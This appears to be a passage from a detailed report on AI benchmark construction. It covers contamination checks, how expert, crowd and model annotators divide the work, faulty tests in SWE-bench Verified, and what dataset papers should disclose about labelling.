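*CoEval* (2026) shows that memorisation can reverse a ranking. The researchers trained a very small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then compared it with the stronger GPT-4o mini on those questions and 100 new ones. The small model beat GPT-4o mini on the public questions, 100% to 84.5%, but lost on the new ones, 74% to 81%. Leakage would usually be less extreme in a real model, since the researchers deliberately trained this one on the test.

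Rewording the public questions is a cheaper method. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) used nine paraphrases of each question and checked whether models did better on the original wording. It found contamination rates of only 0% to 1.7% in three newer multilingual benchmarks, and suggests that older and better-known tests are at greater risk. Paraphrases keep the difficulty nearly constant, so the method avoids the problem of changing annotators. But it could miss a leak like the one in Soofi S, because a model trained on paraphrases might do equally well on every version.

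FrontierMath's held-out problems allow a similar comparison for OpenAI's models. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Main set | 52% | 42% |

Epoch sees no evidence of leakage in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and reports neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences as statistically significant. On Tier 4, both models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had not seen, whereas leakage would produce the opposite result. The simplest explanations are that the models were lucky or that the held-out problems were easier. Easier held-out problems could, however, hide a small advantage from leakage. The two Tier 4 results are also not independent, because both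 models attempted the same 48 problems.

The main set is larger but still inconclusive. GPT-5.4 Pro's 10-point gap there has an interval of about −5 to 25, since only 53 problems were held out. These results also predate the June 2026 revision, in which Epoch corrected or removed 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The corrections could provide another test for memorisation. It would be strong evidence if OpenAI's models had often matched the old, incorrect answers that the company could see, but not those that Epoch held back.

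### How well do the protections work?

Keeping a test private reduces leakage but makes mistakes harder to find. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, publishes its rankings and a few sample questions but keeps the real test private, so other researchers cannot fully reproduce the results. Outsiders found many of the wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public, while few people outside Epoch could check FrontierMath. As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Other researchers could check the problems once they were no longer much use as a test.

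A confidentiality agreement can discourage annotators from sharing questions. It is probably more effective with named experts, who have contracts and reputations to protect, than with anonymous crowd workers, but no study appears to have measured the difference. An agreement also cannot undo a leak, and a team may never discover who was responsible. Secrecy has drawbacks for annotators too. FrontierMath's contributors, for example, did not know at first who was paying for their work.

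Search checks look for test questions in web pages or training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) searched for any run of eight words that also appeared in a benchmark, scored each match with more weight on rare phrases, and removed the whole document if the score was high enough. It acknowledges that this misses paraphrased or translated questions. For example, "The child weighs 18 kg and the doctor has prescribed 15 mg per kilogram" shares no run of eight words with "A girl of 18 kg needs paracetamol at 15 mg/kg", although the calculation is the same.

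Soofi S's developers have since added a search of this kind, though it would probably have missed many of their paraphrased GPQA questions and the German translations. They now also address the cause more directly by checking each benchmark's original publication to confirm which parts are meant for training.

Some teams also add a canary string to their files, a long random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, the file was almost certainly in its training data. But a model that fails to complete it may still have seen the questions, because people can copy a question without the string. GPQA's files contain a canary string, but the questions still ended up in Soofi S's training data.

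## What does human work at every stage add to a final check?

A reviewer at the end of a project can reject or repair a bad question, but by then the team has chosen its sources and subjects. People who work on earlier stages can prevent faults that are hard or impossible to fix later. SuperGPQA is the clearest example, because M-A-P changed who did what after its first attempt went badly. Final review can still be enough when the drafts are good and the facts are easy to check.

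When humans work at every stage, they make decisions from the choice of sources through to grading, though software may still draft or screen items. In a project with only a final review, people first see the items after something else has produced them.

### What a final reviewer can fix

Suppose a language model drafts 200 pharmacy questions from a revision website, and a pharmacist first sees them when they are finished.

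| Fault | What the pharmacist can do at the end | What someone could have done earlier |
|---|---|---|
| The dose question lacks "in a single dose" | Add the words | Write the question more carefully |
| The answer key says 2.25 ml, not 11.25 ml | Correct it | Solve the problem independently |
| The website's answers are often wrong | Check all 200 answers | Choose a better source |
| No question covers drug interactions | Point out the gap | Include the topic in the plan |
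| Models have already trained on the website | Reject the questions | Use unpublished cases |

The pharmacist can fix the first two faults in minutes. An unreliable website is harder to deal with at the end, because it takes 200 checks to correct a problem that one decision at the start would have avoided. Adding the missing questions about drug interactions is writing work rather than a final check. And if models have already trained on the website, reviewing the questions won't make them unfamiliar to those models.

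### How SuperGPQA moved its experts to the start

M-A-P says it wasted a significant part of the early funding for *SuperGPQA* on weak questions from sources that students had chosen. It then divided the work differently:

1. Experts chose the sources and supplied the original questions.
2. Students translated the questions and turned them into multiple choice. Language models suggested wrong options, which the students checked.
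3. Software removed badly formatted questions and near-duplicates. Language models then answered the rest and looked for problems such as missing information.
4. Experts solved and revised the suspicious questions, with full access to the web. In interviews afterwards, they said they had spent over 30 minutes on each.
5. The team removed more of the questions that models found easy.

The experts therefore worked at the start and near the end, and students did most of the work in between. Spending thirty minutes on each of the 26,529 published questions would have taken about 13,300 hours. M-A-P had just over 80 experts, so each would have needed about four weeks of full-time work.

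This arrangement can miss a wrong answer that doesn't look suspicious. One of M-A-P's sample questions, which it labels easy, treats it as true that the ballet *Sylvia* dates from the Paris Commune of 1871. The ballet premiered in 1876, so the answer key appears to be wrong.

Students also struggled to judge the wrong options that models suggested, especially when a question asked which statement was incorrect. In one such question, about the movement of the gut, the intended answer was the false statement that this movement breaks large food molecules into smaller ones. Enzymes do that. But other options, such as stimulating the pancreas to produce enzymes, were also false, so the question had several right answers. M-A-P had students rewrite questions of this type in a standard format, which lists numbered statements first and then gives combinations of them as the options.

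M-A-P collected a similar number of reference books for each of the 285 subfields, but science, engineering and medicine still supplied 77% of the final questions because more of their questions met the standards for quality and difficulty. A team that wants even coverage has to check the balance of subjects again after filtering, while it can still add questions.

### Why a reviewer needs the source

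The experts' screenshots of their sources made review much faster, and one question that failed M-A-P's inspection shows why. It asks for the resistance of a resistor made from a hollow cylinder of carbon "as shown below", but the diagram is missing.

The diagram matters because the answer depends on which way the current flows. Let ρ be the resistivity of the carbon, L the length of the cylinder, and a and b its inner and outer radii. If the current flows from one end to the other, the resistance is

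R = ρL / (π(b² − a²)) ≈ 0.20 ohms

If it flows outwards from the inner surface to the outer one, the resistance is

R = ρ ln(b/a) / (2πL) ≈ 0.0025 ohms

The answer key gives 2.5 with no unit. That matches the second result if the unit is thousandths of an ohm, so the question seems to have lost both its diagram and its unit between the source and the draft. A reviewer with a screenshot could restore both in a minute. Without one, the reviewer would have to infer the diagram from the answer key, and could then no longer use the question to check the key.

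### Did SuperGPQA reject 63% of its early questions?

Jin and colleagues write that SuperGPQA's first attempt at broader crowdsourcing "rejected 63% of submissions" and led to a shift to "expert-only annotation". M-A-P's description of the early stage gives no rejection rate. Three of SuperGPQA's lead authors also worked on KINA, so the figure may come from the project's records. But readers can't check which submissions the figure covers, or whether questions that experts later repaired were counted as rejected.

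The claim about expert-only annotation is misleading, because students continued to rewrite the questions.

### When early expert work pays for itself

A high rejection rate makes cheap questions expensive, because the project also pays to write and review the ones it throws away. If *w* is the cost of writing a question, *r* the cost of reviewing it and *a* the share of questions that reviewers accept, the cost per accepted question is

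C = (w + r) / a

The costs in the table are invented. The first column uses the 63% rejection rate as reported, and the second shows a hypothetical case in which experts choose the sources.

| | Students choose sources | Experts choose sources |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including sourcing | $10 | $25 |
| Review | $20 | $20 |
| Share accepted | 37% | 80% |
| Cost per accepted question | $81 | $56 |

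The experts' questions cost two and a half times as much to write but are cheaper overall. At these prices, using experts saves money as long as reviewers accept more than about 56% of their questions.

Using experts' sources saves money only when review is expensive. If a review cost $2, an accepted question would cost about $34 with experts' sources and $32 with students'. Early expert work is therefore most valuable for difficult questions, such as those that took SuperGPQA's experts over half an hour each.

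Repairing rejected questions can also remove the advantage of experts' sources. If reviewers could repair half of the rejected questions for an extra $15 each, the cost would fall to about $51 with students' sources and $52 with experts' sources. A question with missing words or an unclear option is often worth repairing, but one that is too easy or comes from an unreliable source may need so much work that writing a new one is cheaper.

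The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every bad question. If they accept all the sound questions but miss a tenth of the bad ones, the error rate among accepted questions depends on the quality of the drafts. When 37 of 100 drafts are sound, reviewers accept those 37 and about six bad ones, so about 15% of the accepted questions are bad. When 80 are sound, they accept those 80 and two bad ones, so about 2% are bad, roughly a sixth of the earlier rate.

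### Freelancers from the job post to the grade

Upwork, which runs a website where clients hire freelancers, built *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses human experts before and after the model does its work. It turns 322 jobs from the site into tests for AI agents. Clients had already paid people to do these jobs, so the tasks almost certainly occur in practice.

The company hired freelancers with top ratings on the site and perfect job satisfaction scores, who worked at three stages:

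- **Screening:** they checked whether each job post contained enough information to do the work and whether it revealed personal data. A second freelancer verified the jobs that qualified.
- **Writing criteria:** they divided each job into 5 to 20 criteria and marked each one as critical, important, optional or a mistake to avoid.
- **Grading:** they marked each AI submission pass or fail on every criterion and explained their decisions.

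The written explanations could help a developer see why a model failed, which a single score can't show. But human grading has to be repeated for each model. With 5 to 20 criteria per job, grading one model's attempt at all 322 jobs takes between 1,610 and 6,440 judgements.

The freelancers could reject unclear jobs, but they could not add the complicated ones that Upwork had already excluded. Upwork had kept only fixed-price jobs with one milestone and clear requirements, which Yi and colleagues describe as simple work.

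For privacy reasons, they also didn't see the client's messages or the work the client received. Their criteria therefore reflect how a specialist would read the job post, which may differ from what satisfied the client. If the post asked for "a modern logo" and the client rejected three designs for being too plain, the criteria would not include the preference for something less plain, which only the client could have supplied.

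Yi and colleagues argue that using freelancers at every stage keeps the benchmark close to professional standards. Their design does not test this, because it includes no version in which software wrote the criteria for the same jobs.

### When experts only review at the end

Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) built *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* to test whether models know the facts about a language that teachers need when children learn to read. It has one set of questions for Kiswahili in Kenya and another for English in the United Kingdom. One Kiswahili question tests whether a model knows that the letters "d" and "h" in "fedha", the word for money, stand for a single consonant sound.

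The team chose the source documents for each language, typically 6 to 11 curriculum documents, teacher guides and pupils' books. Language models then extracted facts, wrote questions and checked them for problems such as duplicates and clues to the answer. Software narrowed the set using the answers of ten models, mainly by dropping questions that every model got right. Experts first saw the questions after this selection.

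| Stage | Kiswahili | English |
|---|---|---|
| Questions before selection | 307 | 377 |
| Questions after selection | 150 | 140 |
| Questions after expert review | 135 | 137 |

The experts kept 90% of the Kiswahili questions and 98% of the English ones, though they edited some. Involving experts earlier could therefore have saved little money on rejected questions. Short facts about grammar and spelling are also quicker to check than most graduate-level problems. People had also contributed before the final review by choosing reliable sources, and the models had recorded where they found each fact.

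But the experts could work only with the questions left after selection, so they couldn't restore what the software had removed. It had removed every Kiswahili question for Grade 0 and 80% of those on how people use language in context, though both groups were small to begin with. The selection did not change how the ten models ranked, so it probably did little harm to comparisons between them. Still, no one can use this benchmark to find out whether a small model has mastered the earliest material.

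The Kiswahili review also shows the value of a second expert with different knowledge. A teaching specialist reviewed all 150 questions, removed 12 and corrected 9. A native speaker with expertise in early literacy then reviewed the remaining 138, removed another 3 and edited 10. The second expert changed or removed about 9% of the questions that the first had passed. Many of the edits added correct answers that the model had left out of the answer key, which a fluent speaker is well placed to notice.

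### Ten points of human judgement

*QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) falls between these two designs. It tests whether software can warn people when harmless details in a message together reveal a private fact. In one example, a guest asks a host for a fridge that stays cold, the carbohydrate content of meals and a juice box by the bed. The guest never mentions diabetes, but the requests together point to it.

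Language models drafted all 5,000 messages, and people made judgements at ten points:

| Stage | What people did | Could this change the benchmark? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Checked 200 invented senders, wrote 12 of the 20 situations, and decided what each situation allowed a sender to reveal | Yes |
| Matching senders to situations | Rated 500 pairings to test the models' ratings | No |
| Quality check | Wrote the 15 criteria, decided unclear cases and repaired rejected messages | Yes |
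| Audit | Reviewed 400 messages that had passed automatically | No |
| Detection test | Looked for revealing details in 200 messages, first alone and then with a model's suggestions | No |

People could change the benchmark at six of the ten points, and at the other four they measured how well the process or the task worked. Four of the benchmark's authors did all the human annotation, so their judgements may be more alike than outside reviewers' would be.

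The audit measured what the automatic quality check had missed. Two people reviewed each of the 400 messages, first without seeing the models' verdicts and then with a chance to revise their own. Both passed 242 messages, both failed 38, and they disagreed on 120. After correcting for the audit's oversampling of messages with warnings, *QuasiLeak-Bench* estimates that a reviewer would find no serious fault in about 82% of the messages that had passed the automatic check.

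The number of faults the audit found depended heavily on the reviewer. One person passed 192 of 200 messages and another passed only 109. In 107 of the 120 disagreements, the stricter of the two reviewers failed the message. Cohen's kappa was 0.20, though it can be low when most verdicts are the same. The hardest question was whether a group of details revealed the private fact, which depends partly on what the reader knows. The 38 messages that both reviewers failed are therefore the best evidence of real faults.

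The audit left these faults in the benchmark, but they seem to have had little effect on the ranking of models. The ranking on the 242 messages that both reviewers passed correlated at 0.95 with the ranking on all 5,000.

*QuasiLeak-Bench* also includes a useful experiment on the earlier stages, although it varied the software and not the people. The team used the same 200 plans to generate messages in three ways, then applied the same quality check:

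| How the software produced the message | Share accepted |
|---|---|
| Wrote the details and the message in one step | 55.5% |
| Chose the details first, then wrote the message | 73.5% |
| Chose the details, tested them, then wrote the message | 78.0% |

When the software did everything in one step, a single detail was often enough to reveal the secret. Choosing the details first prevented many of these failures. At these rates, a team that wanted 5,000 accepted messages would need about 9,000 one-step drafts but only 6,400 from the full process. The experiment supports the idea that better early work means the final check rejects fewer messages. It does not show whether people would improve the early stages by as much, or whether the accepted messages were any better.

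### What developers could not fix in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Its tasks come from problems reported on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and automatic tests check whether the model's solution works. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, so OpenAI had software developers review tasks and released a smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes it as 500 human-validated tasks from 12 open-source projects.

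Expert screening of public material was not enough for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for recommending that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

The first was faulty tests. OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. For example, a test might require a particular function name that the task never mentioned. Tasks that models often fail are more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

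Even so, the faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark, or about 82 of the 500. A model that failed all of them could score no more than about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the tests may have caused much of the remaining gap to 100%. The 84% limit is approximate because a test that rejects one working solution may accept another.

A more thorough review might have caught these faults, since a developer could have tried several valid solutions on each task. No review could have fixed the second problem, which was that models had trained on some of the tasks and their solutions, because these were already public before the reviewers started work. A model that has memorized the original solution may also pass a faulty test that rejects other working solutions, so the two problems can make each other worse.

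Someone working at the sourcing stage could have reduced the earlier exposure by using private code or asking developers to create new tasks. That would have cost more and would not have prevented leaks after publication. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### How a trial could isolate the effect of timing

None of these projects shows how much the timing of human work matters. SuperGPQA changed its sources and its division of labour at the same time, and M-A-P did not publish error rates for before and after the change. UpBench and the Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark test different skills, so their designs can't be compared directly. Nangia and colleagues' randomised trial of feedback during writing comes closer, but the groups that received feedback also lost their weakest writers during the trial.

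A trial would need to keep the annotators the same and change only the stages at which they work. A team could recruit one pool of experts and assign them at random to three groups:

- **Final review:** experts check finished drafts.
- **Sources and final review:** experts also choose the sources.
- **Every stage:** experts plan the subjects, choose the sources, supervise the writing and check the results.

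All three groups would need the same list of subjects, the same students or software to write the drafts, and the same difficulty filter. Each group should also have the same total expert hours, or the third might do better only because it had more expert time. With 100 hours, the first group could review 200 questions for half an hour each. The second might spend 60 hours on sources and have time for only 80 reviews. The trial would show whether better sources make up for fewer checks.

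In the second and third groups, the person who chose a source should not review the questions that came from it. An expert who trusted an unreliable textbook at the start would probably trust it again at the end, so the final check would lose much of its value.

Outside experts would then audit a random sample of the accepted questions without knowing which group had produced them. They should also record missing subjects, search for earlier public copies of the questions, and judge how closely the questions match real work. An error rate alone would not measure most of the benefits expected from early human work.

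The trial would need about 430 questions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 5%, if the errors were independent. If each expert handled five questions and the errors within each expert's set had a correlation of 0.05, it would need about 520 questions per group, and therefore at least 104 experts per group. At half an hour per question, auditing all three groups would take about 780 hours, or twice that with two auditors per question.

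## How can experts, crowds and language models share the work?

A project that cannot afford experts for every item can have them set a standard that cheaper annotators must meet, label only the items that others find uncertain, or correct the labels a language model has given every item. All three methods save expert time, but a wrong label that nobody doubts may never reach an expert.

### Why teams trust experts but seldom hire them

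The ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed saw expert annotators as the gold standard, but most could not afford to use them regularly. For each project, they had to decide whether the task needed expertise or could go to a crowd, and whether it needed people at all. Two had found that models made fewer mistakes than people, but that the models' mistakes were harder to explain.

Teams can use limited expert time to create gold labels, a small set of trusted answers for checking other annotators. Four interviewees had done such checks, and those who used gold labels stressed that the set must represent the whole task. For example, if a pharmacist's gold set contains only dose calculations, the team won't be able to use it to detect that an annotator misunderstands drug interactions.

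All ten interviewees worked in research in North America, so companies with large annotation budgets may choose differently.

### Experts set a standard for the crowd

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can foresee car crashes, arson and other dangers from the moments before they happen. Three researchers first labelled 60 videos separately, discussed their disagreements, and then wrote guidelines that other people could follow. For example, annotators should describe what they can see, such as someone holding an object and moving quickly towards another person, rather than write that the person "intends to attack".

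Mechanical Turk workers then took a test on 50 of the researchers' videos. To join the project, they had to match more than 98% of the researchers' risk labels and more than 90% of their timestamps and descriptions. Seven workers qualified, but Luo and colleagues do not report how many took the test.

With one risk label per video, a worker must label all 50 videos correctly to score "more than 98%", because a single mistake leaves them at exactly 98%. A worker who is right 95% of the time would pass that part of the test about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), and one who is right 99% of the time would fail it about 40% of the time. The researchers themselves had reached 96% consensus on their 60 videos.

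A test this strict can turn a crowd into a small trained team. If each of the 1,648 videos had one annotator, the seven workers would have labelled about 235 each, all following the same detailed guidelines. Their results are weak evidence of what ordinary crowd workers would do. The test may also exclude people who disagree for good reasons, since viewers with different backgrounds may see different dangers in a video of a protest.

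The evidence for the quality of the crowd's labels is also unclear. In the main text, Luo and colleagues report that the crowd agreed with experts on 100% of risk labels, but their appendix gives the same result for two undergraduates who had three hours of training and labelled 20 videos. Perfect agreement on 20 videos is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 86%.

### Giving each pool a different judgement

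A team can also divide the work by the kind of knowledge each question needs. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI tutors help students learn or undermine them, for example by handing over answers. Language models generated the test items from existing science and maths problems, and three pools of annotators checked them. The table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several annotators and corrects for chance.

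| Pool | What the check was for | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Six undergraduates | Is the science sound and the question realistic? | 0.82 |
| Three doctoral students with teaching experience | Does the item pose the intended risk to learning? | 0.74 |
| 24 Prolific workers with degrees in science, technology or maths | Do the labels hold up with a wider group? | 0.69 |

This division of work reserves the scarcest annotators for the question that needs teaching experience. The annotator pool and the task changed together, so the falling kappa does not show that the crowd was less reliable. The usual labels are also misleading here, since the "crowd" already had degrees while the undergraduates were still studying for theirs. A fair comparison would have all three pools answer the same question about the same items.

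The checks probably covered only part of the benchmark. Hazra and colleagues write that the undergraduates verified every item, but each labelled 250 items and every item needed two labels. At that rate, six people could cover 750 items, or about 13% of the benchmark's 5,955.

### Passing uncertain items to an expert

Suppose three crowd workers each mark a question as sound or flawed. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will agree on 52% of the questions (0.8³ + 0.2³), and an expert reviews the other 48%. If the expert is always right, the only errors left are the 0.8% of questions (0.2³) that all three workers got wrong. A majority vote without the expert would leave 10.4% wrong.

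At $0.10 for a crowd label and $3 for an expert label, the average cost is

3 × $0.10 + 0.48 × $3 = $1.74 per question

This compares with $3 for sending everything to the expert.

The saving depends on workers disagreeing about flawed questions. If all three workers lack the same knowledge, they will all approve the same flawed question and the expert will never see it. Nahum and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, were often unanimous and wrong. A team should also send the expert a random sample of the unanimous items, to check whether unanimity is reliable for that task.

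### Models label first and people handle the rest

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdAgent*, built a system that chooses between models and people according to their accuracy and cost. It usually works as follows:

1. A large language model, GPT-4o mini, labels everything.
2. Smaller models train on the labels that are most likely to be right, then label the items themselves.
3. The system combines the labels into a confidence score for each item, giving more weight to sources that did well on a gold set.
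4. People label a varied selection of the items with the lowest confidence.
5. The cycle repeats until every item is above a confidence threshold or the money runs out.

One test used 4,000 items, each labeled for whether a sentence follows from a text and a picture. GPT-4o mini's first labels were 77.9% correct and cost $0.50. The full process reached 88.45% accuracy for $11.77, including $8.84 for 589 human labels. Qin and colleagues estimate that reaching the same accuracy with human labels alone would have cost $53.07.

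The system was good at finding mistakes. The first 200 human labels raised accuracy by 2.67 points, equivalent to correcting about 107 labels. More than half of the items sent to people therefore had wrong labels, compared with about 21% of all items at that point.

The cost comparison is less reliable. The "human" labels came from the dataset's existing answer key, so the simulated workers never made mistakes. The $53.07 is the price of labelling 88.45% of the items perfectly, at 1.5 cents each, and leaving the rest blank. Real crowd workers would make errors and might need several labels per item, which would raise the cost of both methods. The $11.77 also excludes the 500 gold labels, which at the same price would add $7.50 and reduce the saving from 78% to 64%.

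Specialist labels would raise the costs much more. In a test on COVID-19 diagnosis, Qin and colleagues list $5.40 for 36 human labels. At their stated price of $1.50 per specialist label, those 36 labels would cost $54.

The errors that remained are a bigger problem for anyone building a benchmark. By the end of the 4,000-item test, no item was left below the confidence threshold, which is normally 99%, yet 462 labels were wrong. All of them were among the 3,411 items that people had not labelled. If *q* is the share of items that people label correctly and *r* is the error rate among the rest, the final error rate is

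(1 − q) × r = (1 − 0.147) × 0.135 ≈ 11.5%

To reduce this to 2% without a better way of finding the mistakes, people would have to label about 85% of the items, and most of the saving would disappear. The method is therefore better suited to training data than to an answer key.

### Can a model stand in for the expert?

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, August 2025) compared six models with experts in finance, law and biomedicine. The models labelled 200 items from each of five existing datasets, using the guidelines written for human annotators. The four models without built-in step-by-step reasoning matched the experts' labels 64% to 69% of the time on average, but their results ranged from 43–47% on one legal dataset to 84–87% on another.

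Asking these models to reason step by step lowered their average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were usually slightly better, but few of the differences were statistically significant.

Tseng and colleagues also had three models read each other's explanations and label the items again. Accuracy improved, and agreement became almost perfect within two rounds. But the models still agreed on many wrong labels, so their consensus was poor evidence of correctness. Claude rarely changed its answer, even when another model had given the right one. The other two changed theirs more often, though sometimes from right to wrong.

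The study did not measure how often a new expert would match the original labels, so part of the gap may come from disagreement among experts. The datasets were also public, so the answers may have been in some models' training data. All six models are now well behind the best available.

Results with newer models suggest that some expert judgements are still hard to reproduce. In Baig and colleagues' 2026 test on AI safety proposals, even the best model fell well short of the estimated agreement among researchers. That task depends heavily on opinion, so the result may not apply to tasks with firmer answers, such as classifying contract clauses.

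Hazra and colleagues used a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a DeepSeek model to decide whether tutors' replies were harmful. To check these verdicts, two doctoral students with teaching experience judged a sample of 900 single replies and 300 conversations. The reported kappa is 0.76, but it is unclear from the description of the check whether this measures agreement between the two students or between the students and the models. Only agreement between the students and the models would show that the models could replace the students.

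### When models help to build the test that scores them

Using a model's labels in an answer key can give that model an unfair advantage. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the first model's answers become the key, that model scores 100%. The second scores 68%, because it matches the key when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). An expert who answers every question correctly scores only 80%.

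In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 4,312 tweets, asking how long each poster would stay in the city tagged in the tweet. Nobody knew the true answers. The team collected labels from about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers and six models, dropped the two models that agreed least with the others, and combined the labels of the remaining four.

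The crowd's combined labels matched the models' combined labels on only 36% of tweets. Yu and colleagues sided with the models in 269 of the disagreements they list as resolved and with the crowd in 28. They discarded many other tweets as too unclear. They had reason to prefer the models, since many workers seemed to have judged the length of a visit to a particular place instead of the stay in the city, but no independent expert checked their decisions.

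Three of the four models that helped make the answer key were then scored against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 score of 0.83, while the crowd's labels scored only 0.37. The crowd's low score partly reflects how the team settled disagreements, so it is weak evidence that people are worse at the task.

The size of any advantage for the models is unknown. Claude 3 Haiku also contributed to the key but scored no higher than 0.46. GLM-4V did not contribute and got the best score, 0.86, though it could still have benefited if it tends to make the same mistakes as the models that did.

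The crowd's agreement figure has a similar problem. Yu and colleagues repeatedly removed the worker with the lowest estimated competence until Krippendorff's alpha reached at least 0.6. The final average of 0.68 is therefore partly a result of this rule.

Using models to choose the questions can also affect those models' scores. Luo and colleagues selected difficult videos by looking for disagreement among five models, then tested at least two of the same models, MiMo-RL and MiMo-SFT. This could put those two at a disadvantage, because at least one of the five must have been wrong whenever they disagreed.

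The simplest protection is to create the answer key without using any model that will be tested. If that is impossible, experts who have not seen the models' answers can label a random sample. The team can then check whether the models rank in the same order when scored against the experts' labels.

### What readers can check

Readers often have too little information to spot these problems. Eight of Harvey and colleagues' ten interviewees informally checked some of the annotations, but the results went unpublished. Projects also rarely test whether an annotator gives the same answer on different days, although this would be useful when there is only one expert. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of more than 80,000 language-processing papers, only 56 of which reported such a test.

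Audits have found gaps in how papers report their labelling. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2020), R. Stuart Geiger and colleagues examined papers that used human-labelled data to classify tweets. They checked whether each paper reported who the labellers were, what qualifications and training they had, whether several people labelled the same items, and what crowd workers were paid. Reporting varied widely. A 2021 follow-up applied similar checks to papers from many other disciplines.

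Klie and colleagues found similar gaps in papers that introduced datasets. Among those that used human annotation, 52% mentioned no method of managing annotators, such as training or a qualification test, and only 18% estimated the error rate of their data. Of the papers that had to combine several labels into one, 46% did not make clear how they did it. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as subpar in 30% of the papers. Some of those teams may have done careful work without describing it, but the survey covered only leading conferences and journals, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

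In DataRubrics (2025), Genta Indra Winata and colleagues propose that peer reviewers score datasets against a standard rubric, with language models helping to apply it. They argue that existing documentation templates describe a dataset without measuring its quality. A rubric would make missing information easier to notice, but neither a reviewer nor a model can confirm from a dataset's paper alone that its description of the data is true.

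A dataset paper should disclose at least these facts:

| Fact | What it lets a reader judge |
|---|---|
| Recruitment | Whether the annotators came from an open platform, a company's network or the authors' own laboratory |
| Qualifications | What "expert" or "crowd" means, including the threshold and how the team checked it |
| Pay | Whether the terms reward care, speed or questions that models fail |
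| Time per item | Whether reviewers could have solved the problem or only read the solution |
| Share of items per writer | Whether a few people's habits dominate the test |
| Use of AI | Which models drafted, labelled or filtered items, and whether the same models appear in the results |
| Rejection rates | How selective the project was with both people and items |

The main uncertainty about Luo and colleagues' seven workers is how typical they are of the platform, which rejection rates would settle. If ten people took the test, the seven who passed might be fairly typical. If 700 took it, they were rare exceptions, and another team could struggle to recruit a similar group.

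Most of these facts are easy to report because crowd platforms and project records usually contain them. Annotators' use of AI is harder to establish, since they may not admit to it. A paper should therefore state what rules the team gave annotators about AI use and how it checked whether annotators followed them.
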